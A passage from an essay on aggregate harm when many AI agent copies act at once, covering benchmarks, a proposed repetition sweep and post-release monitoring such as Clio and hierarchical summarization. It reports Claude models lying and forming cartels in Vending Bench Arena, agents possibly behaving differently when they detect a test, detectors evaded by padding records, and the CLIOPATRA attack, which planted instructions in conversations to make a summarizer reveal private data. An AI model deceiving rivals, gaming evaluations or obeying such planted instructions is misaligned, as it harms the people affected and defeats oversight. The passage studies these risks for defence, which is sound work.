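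Questions also take up users' time. If 10,000 people each spend 15 seconds explaining themselves, they lose more than 41 hours in total. Anthropic lists unnecessary checking among the faults that make Claude annoying. KIberblick describes an example from OpenAI's Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. An agent could treat repeated requests the same way, accepting the first without question and asking once when the pattern becomes unusual.

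An agent can also tell its operator, the company that built the product the agent runs in, that requests of a certain kind seem to be accumulating. The agent can do this without being sure and without burdening the user. But if 500 copies each notice the same thing, the operator gets 500 alerts, so software has to group them before anyone reads them. Until the operator responds, the agent can reasonably go ahead with a message to a volunteer, but it should hold off on anything it can't undo.

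### Who should keep the count

Each party should count the acts that only it can see. An agent can count its own acts within a task. If a user gives it a list of 500 questions for one volunteer, it knows exactly how many messages it would send, so it should judge them together rather than one at a time.

Anthropic advises Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. The comparison only partly fits repeated messages, because half an operation can be worse than none, while withholding the 61st message doesn't make the first 60 less useful. Still, a user who hears about a 60-message limit at the start can prioritize the most important questions.

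Operators know how many customers they have and what those customers use the product for. An operator can keep one count for all the copies serving its customers, set a shared limit and combine duplicate questions. Ordinary software can do this, and it is more reliable than asking each copy to guess what the others are doing.

The developer may be able to see activity across many operators, and it is the only party that can change how every copy responds. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines partly because the company sees patterns that individual conversations may not reveal. Such a guideline could supply the missing n. For example, a developer that knew its model was producing thousands of bug reports a week could instruct every copy to search for duplicates before filing one. The developer's monitoring is also limited, but the developer can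 find out that the total is too high without identifying a culprit.

Only the affected service's operator can see requests from every developer's models and from people, and the operator knows best how much the service can handle. Web servers already have a standard reply meaning "too many requests", which can include a time to wait. An agent that gets this reply should wait. It shouldn't try again from another address, which is what Bidder's Edge did when eBay blocked it.

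A volunteer has no automatic reply of this kind, and counting messages is itself work. It is fairer for the volunteer only to set a limit and for the senders to be responsible for staying within it. The woman whose movements someone is looking up can't set a limit, because she never receives a request and doesn't know that anyone is asking. The companies that run and host the agent therefore have to do all the counting in her case.

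Anthropic tells Claude that it needn't act as if it were the last line of defense against misuse, because the company and the operators have safeguards of their own. This is sensible if one of them is counting the messages. But if the agent relies on the operator, the operator on the developer, and the developer on the service, all 500 messages reach the volunteer. Operators and developers could prevent this by agreeing in advance which of them counts what.

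### Whether models reason this way

The best-known test of how models share a limited resource is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk with one another, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the agents catch a total of 50 tons from a full lake, it returns to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, fishing ends for good. Other versions involve a shared pasture or pollution.

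Most of the 15 models the researchers tested used up the resource. Even the best one made it last the full twelve months in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers traced many failures to the agents' inability to work out how their catches would affect the group in the long run.

The agents did significantly better with a universalization prompt, which told them that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. So the models could act on this reasoning when someone supplied it, though most had not reached it themselves. Some of the improvement may have come from being told the sustainable amount instead of having to calculate it. An agent writing to a volunteer would have to work out the equivalent figure itself.

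In a 2025 replication, Curvo and colleagues found that large models such as GPT-4-turbo could share the resource sustainably with or without the prompt, while smaller models failed without it. This suggests that more capable models need less help, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, suggests the opposite. In their experiments, players could pay into a common fund that benefited everyone. OpenAI's o1 models, which were specially trained to reason step by step, often withheld money and benefited from what others paid, while some models without that training cooperated well. One possible explanation is that better reasoners notice that their payment earns them less than it costs, but don't consider that the other players may be reasoning the same way.

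All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The experiments also differ from the volunteer's situation in ways that probably made cooperation easier. GovSim's five agents knew how many of them there were, could see the state of the lake and met every month. The agents overused the resource more when the researchers stopped them from talking, and copies that serve different users normally can't talk to each other.

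## Testing for aggregate harm before release

A standard safety test gives one agent one request or task at a time, scores what it does, and averages the scores. If the agent sends a polite, useful email to a food bank, the test finds no harm, and it finds none in a hundred similar items either. Adding more items makes the average more precise, but it doesn't test what happens when many of these emails reach the same inbox. A model can therefore pass every item even if a thousand copies of it would send the food bank more email than it could handle.

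### What current benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for comparing models. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), for example, has 150 tasks for coding agents and runs each agent once on each task. It tests for harm that a single run can reveal, such as a script that wipes earlier entries from a log file.

Some benchmarks judge longer stretches of behavior. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 tasks in which each step looks reasonable alone but the whole execution does harm. They tested eight models from the Qwen, Kimi and GLM families in Claude Code, OpenClaw and IFlow, three agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and files). Another model read each complete execution and decided whether the agent had behaved harmfully. In the main results, the share of executions judged harmful ranged from 20.4% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 82.9%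 for GLM-4.6, both in Claude Code.

The framework also made a large difference. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct did harm in 57.8% of tasks in Claude Code, 64.1% in OpenClaw and 74.7% in IFlow. This is a good reason to test the whole agent that customers will use, not only the model inside it.

Feng and colleagues also gave the steps to four safety filters, models that label text as safe or unsafe. None flagged more than 5% of the tasks after seeing only the first step. Seeing all the steps helped, but even the best filter then flagged only 27%.

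This benchmark considers the steps within a task together, as the mosaic theory does with the police's steps within an investigation, but it doesn't consider the combined effect of many tasks. Each task also has a harmful goal behind it. An agent that learned to spot every such goal would still send all thousand emails to the food bank, because every user means well. Newer models may get better scores, but those scores still wouldn't measure whether a model avoids harm that builds up across tasks.

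*SEAM* (2026) tests whether an agent notices a danger that appears only when it combines two harmless facts. The dangers are everyday ones, such as allergies and drug interactions, and the people are fictitious. An agent would need the same ability to recognize that thirty facts about a woman's evenings make a timetable, but *SEAM* tests only pairs of facts.

Developers publish many of their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson reported that these cards contained only one multi-agent evaluation, Vending Bench Arena, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. In Vending Bench Arena, agents compete to make money, and Claude models have lied to rivals and formed cartels there. The evaluation shows how agents treat their competitors, but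 not how a crowd of well-behaved agents affects a bystander. Anderson doesn't list the cards, and developers have released several models since.

Research outside the companies has similar gaps. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on multi-agent security, found that evaluations mostly use fixed, closed systems and often show that a failure happened without isolating what the interaction between agents contributed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also acknowledges "a lot of uncertainty" about how agents interact at scale.

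### A sweep from one agent to a thousand

To find aggregate harm, an evaluator has to vary the number of acts and measure their total effect. A repetition sweep does this by running the same act different numbers of times, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and plotting H(n), the total harm from n acts.

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that can send email. The evaluator first chooses a specific action to test, such as emailing the local food bank to ask whether it can take a chest freezer the user wants to give away.

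The evaluator then builds a simulated food bank whose staff can answer 50 emails a day. Other people send it twenty emails a day, including ten from families who need food that day. If more than 50 emails arrive, the staff answer 50 at random, because they can't tell from the subject lines which are urgent. The evaluator measures harm by counting the families who get no answer by the end of the day. Each family counts as one unit of harm, because even one is enough for someone to notice.

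Before testing the agent, the evaluator runs a simple script that always sends the email. This takes almost no resources and gives H(n) for the act itself. With 100 extra emails, the food bank receives 120 and answers 50 of them, or 42%, so on average 5.8 of the ten families get no answer.

Next, the evaluator replaces the script with copies of the agent, one for each user. The food bank's contact page shows how many emails are waiting, so a copy can find out by checking the page. It can then send the email, wait a day or suggest another charity. The evaluator records these choices as well as the harm.

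| Number of agents | Families unanswered if every agent sends | Emails the agents choose to send | Families unanswered when agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 60 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 150 | 7.1 |

The script's results show that harm starts somewhere between 10 and 100 emails. The evaluator halves this range with each further run and finds, after about seven runs, that the food bank can handle 30 extra emails but falls behind at 31.

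The evaluator must also check whether the agent changes its behavior before that point, since it may hold back too late. Suppose the evaluator tries 50 agents and 42 send the email. About two families now get no answer, yet the share of agents that send has fallen only from 90% at ten agents to 84%.

The food bank can handle 30 extra emails however many agents there are. To avoid harm, the share of n agents that send the email can therefore be at most 30/n, which is 30% for 100 agents and 3% for 1,000. In the bottom row, only 15% of the 1,000 agents send it, but that is still five times the safe share.

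An agent that never emailed anyone would do no harm at any scale, so the evaluator also has to count the users who got an answer. Agents can be too restrained. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents underused a resource even when they shared evidence that it could take more. The food bank agent should pass only if it cuts back before H(n) reaches 1 and still sends its email when there is room.

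The evaluator should run one version of the test in which the copies arrive through the day and another in which they all arrive in the same minute, because checking a queue doesn't reveal emails that other copies are about to send.

The same method works for repetition by one agent, which gets all 1,000 requests and can count them itself. To test for harm from combining facts, the evaluator varies how many facts the agent collects. An agent collects 1, 10 or 100 facts about a fictitious woman, and a separate program uses them to guess where she will be next Tuesday evening. The evaluator measures harm by the accuracy of the guesses instead of by the unanswered families. Lermen and colleagues' comparison of film opinions varied the amount of information in a similar way, but it didn't test whether an agent would stop collecting.

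### Which parts already exist

Engineers have long found a service's limits by raising the load until it falls behind. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such a test on a server that runs a language model. Each five-minute stage had 1.5 times the traffic of the one before, until a queue built up. In the final stage for one model, 3.39 calls arrived per second and the queue grew by 0.61 per second, so the server's capacity was the difference, 2.78 calls per second.

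The same experiments show why an evaluator should keep measuring after the acts stop. After a 107-second burst of traffic at 2.7 times capacity, service stays slow for about 455 seconds while the backlog clears, even though traffic has fallen to 60% of capacity.

*HiveMind* (2026) varied the number of agents using a simulated, rate-limited service. Five agents shared it without trouble, but with ten or more, between 72% and 100% of them failed. A scheduler that made them take turns cut the failure rate to 18% or less. The agents were simple programs that made a fixed series of calls, so the test measured the service's limit but not whether a model would notice it.

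A simulated service also has to handle agents that retry. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 processes that switched to a backup service with a limit of 15 requests a minute. Each rejected process retried two seconds later. If all 100 kept retrying, they would make 3,000 attempts a minute, 200 times the limit. The retries left the service no time to recover.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) comes closest to plotting H(n). The researchers simulated one hour of a market with 0 to 800 trading agents and measured harm as the deepest fall in price, counting a fall of 5% as a flash crash. They ran each setting 50 times and reused the same random noise and shocks across settings, so that any difference came from the agents. The setting with no agents showed that one large program of sales took the price down 9.2% by itself. Without that baseline, the whole fall could have been blamed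 on the agents.

Load tests usually count failed requests. The proposed repetition sweep would use these methods to measure the effects on people, such as the families who get no answer. It would test ordinary acts by well-meaning agents and compare the scale at which harm starts with the scale at which the agents hold back. Developers would run the sweep before releasing a model and publish the resulting curve in its system card.

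### Why a small test can't replace a large one

The best-known evidence against running ten agents and extrapolating to larger groups comes from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), later published in *PNAS*. Quadir summarized it in an August 2026 press release for City St George's, University of London.

In each round of the experiment, two agents drawn at random from a group each picked one of two words. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same word and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and didn't know it belonged to a group. In most cases, the whole group eventually settled on one word.

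In small groups, chance strongly influenced which word won. As the groups grew, one of the words won more often, until above a certain size it always won. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the favored word won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of the time at four increasing group sizes. The size needed for one word to always win was two agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", but about ten thousand for Qwen QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". A test that stopped at 1,000 agents would have missed the second threshold.

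Group size could even reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Quadir reports that Andrea Baronchelli, the senior author, concluded that testers "have to sweep the range".

These tipping points concern preferences between words, and Flint and colleagues didn't measure harm. Their agents also influenced one another directly, while a thousand copies emailing a food bank may never communicate with each other. The food bank's limit is easy to predict from its capacity, but it is harder to predict how the agents will behave as their number grows.

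Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Theory of Scene*. They raised the number of agents in the GovSim simulation from 5 to 100 while keeping the shared resource the same size. The agents couldn't talk to each other. With each of six existing methods of prompting them to reason, the resource had all but collapsed by the time there were 50 agents.

The agents' first choices help explain why. Under two of the prompting methods, agents worked out that a lone agent could safely take half of a full pool, then asked for half regardless of how many others were there. Two such agents could empty the pool. Under two other methods, agents asked for less as the group grew, but the resource still collapsed, much as the food bank did when only 15% of agents emailed it. A seventh method, which Yuan and colleagues designed to make each agent work out its share of what the whole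 group could take, kept the resource going much longer. These tests used a fairly small model with extended reasoning switched off, so stronger models might adapt better.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that group size can change which model looks safest. They asked three models to write selfish and public-spirited strategies for sharing a resource, then ran the strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In groups of four, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in any mix of selfish and public-spirited, and better than those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. At 64, even groups using only Gemini's public-spirited strategies reached just 50% on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best, while the other two models' public-spirited strategies still did well.

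Willis and colleagues also simulated users who copy whichever kind of agent earns more. Groups of four scored 91% on the same scale, compared with 15% for groups of 64. The researchers say their results indicate risks and don't predict exactly what will happen in real use, partly because the games are so simple.

Even when harm clearly grows with the number of agents, it may not follow an obvious rule. Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026), in *WolfSociety*, simulated a financial market in which some agents spread false hype about an asset. In a market of 100 agents, about five manipulators were enough to cause a collapse half the time. In a market of 2,000, it took 44, or 2.2%. An evaluator who tested only the small market might have predicted that five would still be enough, or that it would take the same share, 4.7%, which is 94 agents. Either prediction would have been wrong by a factor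 of two or more. The manipulators meant to do harm, so this isn't aggregate harm in the strict sense, and the researchers chose the cutoffs that defined a collapse.

Some small tests predict the results of large ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how readily agents follow a majority in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. The pattern was the same at every size, though larger groups may have been slightly more susceptible. A test with 50 agents would therefore have given a fair idea of what 500 would do, but the researchers could only confirm this by running the larger groups.

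Adding agents can also improve outcomes. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed an asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, at least when the AI traders had accurate information. A sweep would show the gap between price and true value falling as the number of AI traders rose.

### Keeping the cost down

The four sizes in the food bank example require 1,111 agent runs. Chance affects the results, so the evaluator might repeat everything 20 times, which makes 22,220 runs. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per run, testing one act with one model would cost $11,110. Adding a size of 10,000 would raise the cost to more than $110,000.

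Flint and colleagues simulated groups of up to a million agents without calling the model for every choice. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can be in only 1,365 memory states, so they recorded how likely the model was to pick each word in each state and ran large groups from those stored probabilities. They checked smaller simulations against real model calls, and the results agreed closely.

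An evaluator could do the same for the food bank. The agent's decision depends mainly on how many emails are waiting, so the evaluator could run it 50 times at each of ten queue lengths. Those 500 runs would cost $250 and show how often the agent sends its email at each length. An ordinary program could then use those rates to simulate any number of agents.

Willis and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for testing by having each model write its strategy once, as computer code, and then running that code in every round. People can also read the code before anyone uses it. But a real agent can change its approach during a task in ways that its written strategy doesn't cover.

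Both shortcuts work best when agents affect one another only through something simple, like a queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will run in practice and letting them interact over many rounds, because some failures take time to build up, though it acknowledges that this is harder. A sensible compromise is to use stored decisions to find roughly where harm begins, then run real agents at a few sizes near that point.

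### Simulated victims and suspicious agents

The simulation's results depend on its assumptions about the food bank. If the staff could recognize urgent emails from their subject lines, they would answer all ten families first, and even 1,000 emails about freezers would leave no family waiting. The simulation also leaves out that real staff get tired and may quit. The evaluator can ask a few real food banks how many emails they get and how they sort them, and report the curve under several assumptions.

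If testers skip this work and ask a language model how much harm the emails did, the answer can depend on which model they use. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), two models judged the same set of scenarios involving an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol. One labeled 46.0% of the scenarios as harmful and the other 23.6%, but only 19.6% were labeled harmful by both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns that using language models as judges adds uncertainty unless someone checks their judgments against people's judgments or the facts of the task. Counting unanswered families avoids this problem, although someone still has to decide that they are the right thing to count.

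Agents may also realize that they are in a test. The sweep will underestimate the harm if they then behave more carefully than usual, and overestimate it if they decide that the food bank is imaginary and email it freely. OpenAI's rule about treating side effects as real would prevent that overestimate, but only if the model follows it.

Running a thousand copies doesn't in itself reveal to the agents that they are being tested, because each copy sees only its own user and the queue. But agents might suspect a test if the food bank has a one-page website and no history. To check, the evaluator can build a second version of the food bank with years of newsletters and a few broken links, and compare how often agents email each one. A large difference would suggest that the agents are reacting to the test, though no difference wouldn't prove that they aren't.

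### Choosing which acts to test together

Courts struggled to decide which police steps to count together, and an evaluator running a sweep has to make the same kind of decision about an agent's actions. Suppose the evaluator tests four kinds of email separately, about freezers, volunteering, opening hours and school projects, and expects 20 of each per day. The food bank can answer 30 emails a day beyond its usual 20, so each kind passes. But all 80 arrive in the same inbox as the usual 20. The food bank can answer only 50 of those 100 emails, and half of the ten families get no answer.

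The evaluator should therefore group acts by recipient, as an agent should, and test different kinds of acts together in one sweep, in roughly the proportions the developer expects. The sweep should also include acts by other companies' agents. If those agents already send the food bank 25 emails a day, it can handle only five more. The developer may not know how many emails other agents send, but it can repeat the sweep with a heavier background load and see how quickly the safe number shrinks.

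No developer can test everything an agent might do. The best candidates for testing are acts that used to take people time or money and that someone with limited capacity has to handle, such as bug reports and small legal claims. Testing will still miss acts that nobody thought of, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that some problems may show up only in real use.

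## Detecting aggregate harm in use

After release, a company can monitor what its agents do instead of guessing which acts to test. Suppose a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm that cheats advertisers with fake clicks on their ads. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) uses this example to explain how Anthropic monitors Claude when it operates a computer, an ability the company had released four months earlier.

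Companies have usually monitored their models with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. A classifier that scores each click separately gives the tester and the click farm the same score, because the click is the same. Adding up the scores doesn't help, since 500 clicks at 0.01 each total 5 for both. The tester presses different buttons on one site and asks what broke, while the click farm presses the same kind of ad all day. To see this difference, the company has to keep some description of each click as well as a score.

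### Summarizing the summaries

Anthropic's method, hierarchical summarization, starts with a model reading one interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of words or images). The model summarizes, in a few hundred tokens, what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result.

These summaries are short enough for a model to read hundreds of them together. In the next step, the model usually reads one user's summaries and writes a report on how that person uses the agent. It also grades the harm, using the several levels that Anthropic's instructions describe with examples. Staff review the reports with worrying grades and can open the typical interactions cited in each one to check whether the model has described the pattern correctly.

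Usage-level monitoring means judging a body of activity together instead of scoring each interaction alone. A click farm is easy to recognize from three hundred summaries that each describe a click on an ad. Anthropic also tells the model to flag obvious harm that isn't on its list, which is how the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behavior the team had found by February 2025 was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

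Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the company was also using the method to look for harmful hacking. It wanted to catch activity such as automated influence operations, which may break its rules "only in aggregate".

### What the checks measured

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged that 96% of the summaries were accurate enough, and 98% were complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful.

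A summary can pass this check and still lose the pattern, because the person checking it sees only one interaction. For example, if a man asks every evening where Nora Lind was that day, a summary might say that he asked about a running club's results and leave out her name. That summary would seem complete by itself, but thirty like it would not show that he always asks about the same woman.

Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the reports on whole users are harder to check. Staff first read a report and, if they agreed that it suggested misuse, looked at the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. They found the reports "highly reliable" and compared the grades with their own judgments, but gave no figures.

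This procedure can show how often an alarm is false. It is much worse at finding click farms the system missed, because staff opened the interactions only when a report looked suspicious. To estimate the misses, Anthropic could review a random sample of users with clean reports. It could also run a few simulated click farms and count how many the system catches, which would not require reading anyone's conversations.

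Outside researchers have tested the method on a smaller problem. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, while other models monitored them. The monitors detected 77% of the harmful tasks on average, and usually between 65% and 85%. They usually detected more than 90% when the agents received ordinary harmful requests, such as to write fake news.

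Actions on a computer are harder to judge because each one may have an innocent purpose. In one of the jobs, an agent copied photos into another folder so that someone could steal them later. A monitor given the instruction and the agent's reasoning flagged this, but one given only the commands did not, because they looked like an ordinary backup.

Tian and colleagues found that hierarchical summarization improved detection by up to 13%, with the larger gain for the newer of two monitoring models, but they still considered monitoring too unreliable to depend on by itself. However, they summarized the steps within one job, whereas Anthropic designed the method to find patterns across many jobs. Their success rate also counts only harmful jobs, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

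### Remembering what a user has collected

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much a detector gains by looking across separate sessions. Isak and Dressman divided harmful projects, such as preparing a scam to steal passwords, into jobs that looked harmless, and gave each job to a fresh agent. They then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, a mix of these projects and harmless activity.

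| What the detector considers | Harmful cases caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| An inventory of what the user has obtained (Magnet) | 75.0% | about 95% |

To build Magnet's inventories, experts first list the parts that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model records which of these parts the agent has produced, and the software adds any new ones to the user's inventory. The software flags the user when the inventory contains enough parts for one attack. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and the inventory added only three percentage points more.

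The inventory helps more when someone tries to hide an attack by filling the record with copies. When the researchers repeated one session's messages 25 times, the copies crowded other evidence out of the list of 20 messages. That detector's success rate fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

Magnet doesn't count an item again if it is already in the inventory. This works for harm that comes from combining different items but makes the method useless against repetition, since a thousand clicks would add no more to the inventory than one. It also can't recognize an attack that no expert has listed, which is a serious limit when the dangerous combination is a few facts about one woman's week. The method works only if the user keeps the same account.

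### Looking across many accounts

Anthropic built a different system, Clio, to find patterns across users (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first records what each conversation was about, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model gives each group a title and description. Staff can browse the groups without deciding beforehand what to look for. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test with almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

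Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated and removed the accounts after concluding that someone was coordinating them and that the requests only appeared to come from many independent users.

Clio may have more trouble detecting harm caused by many people acting independently. Suppose 500 people who don't know each other ask Claude to write to the same charity volunteer. Clio's summaries leave out anything that could identify a person or a small organization, so staff might see only a large group of people writing to charities. This protects the volunteer's privacy, but it also hides that all 500 messages are going to one person. Simple software that counts how many emails Claude sends to each address would reveal this immediately.

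Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent. It is also unsuited to finding a single extreme case, because it shows only what many conversations have in common.

### Limits that someone can wait out

The simplest way to monitor usage is to count actions and set a limit. Suppose a company lets each account send 100 emails a day and resets the count at midnight. A user can send 100 at 11:58 p.m. and 100 more at 12:01 a.m., so 200 arrive within a few minutes. Footnote 9 of *Chatrie* raised the same problem about police requests for location records.

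If a limit of a hundred emails a day resets at midnight, a user can send a hundred late in the evening and another hundred at 12:01 a.m. A rolling window prevents this by counting the emails sent in the previous 24 hours, so the user has to wait until the following evening to send more. The software has to store the time of each recent email instead of a single count, which is easy for a hundred emails.

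A rolling window still allows 100 emails in one minute, and it allows 90 a day forever. The company can prevent both by also limiting emails to, say, ten a minute and 1,000 in any 30 days. The next table shows how many emails get through under different rules if they all go to one recipient.

| What the senders try | 100 per account, reset at midnight | 100 per account in any 24 hours | The same, plus 1,000 in any 30 days | 100 per recipient in any 24 hours |
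|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account sends 200 around midnight | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One account sends 90 a day for 30 days | 2,700 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Fifty accounts send 90 each in a day | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 100 |
| 500 people send one each in a day | 500 | 500 | 500 | 100 |

Limits on single accounts don't address the last two rows, whatever window the company chooses. A limit on emails to each recipient does, but each company can count only what its own agents send, so five companies with the same limit could still send one person 500 emails in a day.

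People do spread activity over thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could plausibly reach. AI News reports that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests for training data with ordinary ones. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

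A website can look for a total that seems wrong before it examines individual accounts. Suppose a restaurant usually gets five stars from 40 of every 100 reviewers, and one week it gets them from 75. Any one of those reviews could be honest, but the total suggests that someone is manipulating the ratings. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measure this kind of distortion first, then add the evidence to the score of each account that took part.

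The scores identify manipulators only if the same accounts take part repeatedly. To test this, the researchers kept the manipulated events the same but assigned them to fewer and fewer accounts. A manipulating account scored higher than an ordinary one 50% of the time with the least reuse, which is no better than chance, and 79.7% of the time with the most. So a website may be able to tell that its ratings are false without being able to tell which accounts are responsible. In that case, it can still discount that week's ratings.

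### Tracing an agent to its owner

Those affected by an agent's actions often can't tell who is running it. In 2026 an agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI had separately noticed something odd in one of its own tests, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

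Chocron and colleagues propose a way to quickly link an agent to the account responsible for it. An authorized party, such as the police or a website's abuse team, places a marker where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference number in a reply to one of the agent's emails. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the number appears next to the account in the logs of the company that hosts the model. The authorized party tells the hosting companies which marker to search for and roughly when the agent read it. Each company searches only that short period and returns a list of possible matches for someone to review, without revealing unrelated conversations.

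This works only if the hosting company keeps logs and cooperates, and the agent reads the marker. If the agent's owner runs the model on private computers, there is no log to search.

In the researchers' tests, exact reference numbers worked every time in conversations if the owner didn't filter what the agent read. A dishonest owner could remove or rewrite these numbers, so the researchers also tried marking conversations through meaning and style, using features such as a caller's mood. They put five features into each conversation and counted a match if the hosting company found at least three. This identified 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of 180,000 unmarked ones. When an owner knew which features the researchers might use and rewrote them, the identification rate fell to 19.2%. For marked web pages, the rate fell only from 96.9% to 93.9%, but 10.6% of unmarked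 pages also matched.

If 10,000 conversations are going on during the search period, a false-match rate of 1.5% means that about 150 innocent ones will match along with the right one. A stricter test that required six of nine features would reduce this to about 20, but it missed a fifth of the marked conversations.

Tracing is most useful when a single source repeats an action, such as a badly configured agent that keeps sending requests to the same website. If 500 people's agents each send a volunteer one email, tracing leads to 500 people who did nothing wrong. It could still show that most of the agents run on the same model, and the developer could then change how every copy of it behaves.

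### The file on the user

Usage-level monitoring creates a record much like the ones that worried judges in the location cases. A company has to keep a man's questions and compare them to discover that he has asked about Nora on thirty evenings. The same questions may reveal his illnesses, debts and politics. His conversations may include a diagnosis, whereas his location records might show only that he visited a clinic.

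Once this record exists, the government can ask for it. According to Anthropic's account of government requests, law enforcement can request the content of conversations, and a US agency can ask the company to preserve data for 90 days. *Chatrie* concerned phone location records, so it doesn't settle what the police need to get someone's conversations with an AI.

One safeguard is to restrict who can see the results. Anthropic applies the same access rules to its summaries as to the original conversations, so people can't use a summary to learn about conversations they aren't allowed to read. But the report covering all of a user's conversations should probably have stricter rules, because it puts on one page what would otherwise take days of reading to find.

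Aggregated reports offer stronger protection. In ordinary use, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information. When Anthropic audited the results from 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the groups that staff could see. But when Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off both protections, and staff can link the results to particular accounts because they need to know which accounts to act on. The protections are therefore missing from the searches that pose the greatest risk to individual users. Anthropic limits these results to a small number of authorized staff and doesn't ban anyone automatically based on Clio alone.

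Even the aggregated descriptions can leak private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, which contained invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. They planted conversations similar to their target's so that Clio would group them together and the group would be large enough to keep. The planted text also contained instructions that made the summarizing model reveal private details. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, almost always correctly. The attack worked less often when the collection was larger.

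Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 Anthropic described a trial in which three outside research groups each studied aggregated results from about 250,000 conversations. Auditors from Imperial College London couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an outsider who plants conversations, and they doubt that filters will be enough without a formal guarantee such as differential privacy. An attack on the real system might require planting millions of conversations, which would be difficult but perhaps possible for people who already control thousands of accounts.

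Protecting users in this way also makes the results less reliable. Anthropic found that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The company would need someone to read the actual conversations before banning people based on those categories.

The third safeguard is to delete records quickly, because nobody can steal or demand a conversation that no longer exists. But a company that deletes everything after seven days never sees more than a week of the man's questions about Nora. In 2025 Anthropic extended its data storage to five years for consumers who agree to the use of their data in training, partly to improve its detection of harmful use, according to a summary by Plushcap (2025). Phone carriers kept the location records in *Carpenter* for the same length of time.

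A company that keeps only counts can enforce a limit on emails, but it can't tell what someone could do by combining thirty facts. A company can also monitor fewer things. Anthropic, for example, introduced hierarchical summarization for computer use, where Claude acts on other people's websites, and later extended it to hacking. A company worried about overloaded volunteers could likewise count outgoing emails without monitoring conversations about a user's health.

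These measures give users reasonable protection against curious employees and careless publication. They do much less to prevent someone from singling out a person and looking back through their conversations. Only deleting the records prevents that, but it also destroys the evidence of slow patterns. It therefore makes sense to keep detailed records only where the possible harm is serious and builds up slowly, as it does for Nora, and to use short-lived counts for emails and clicks.

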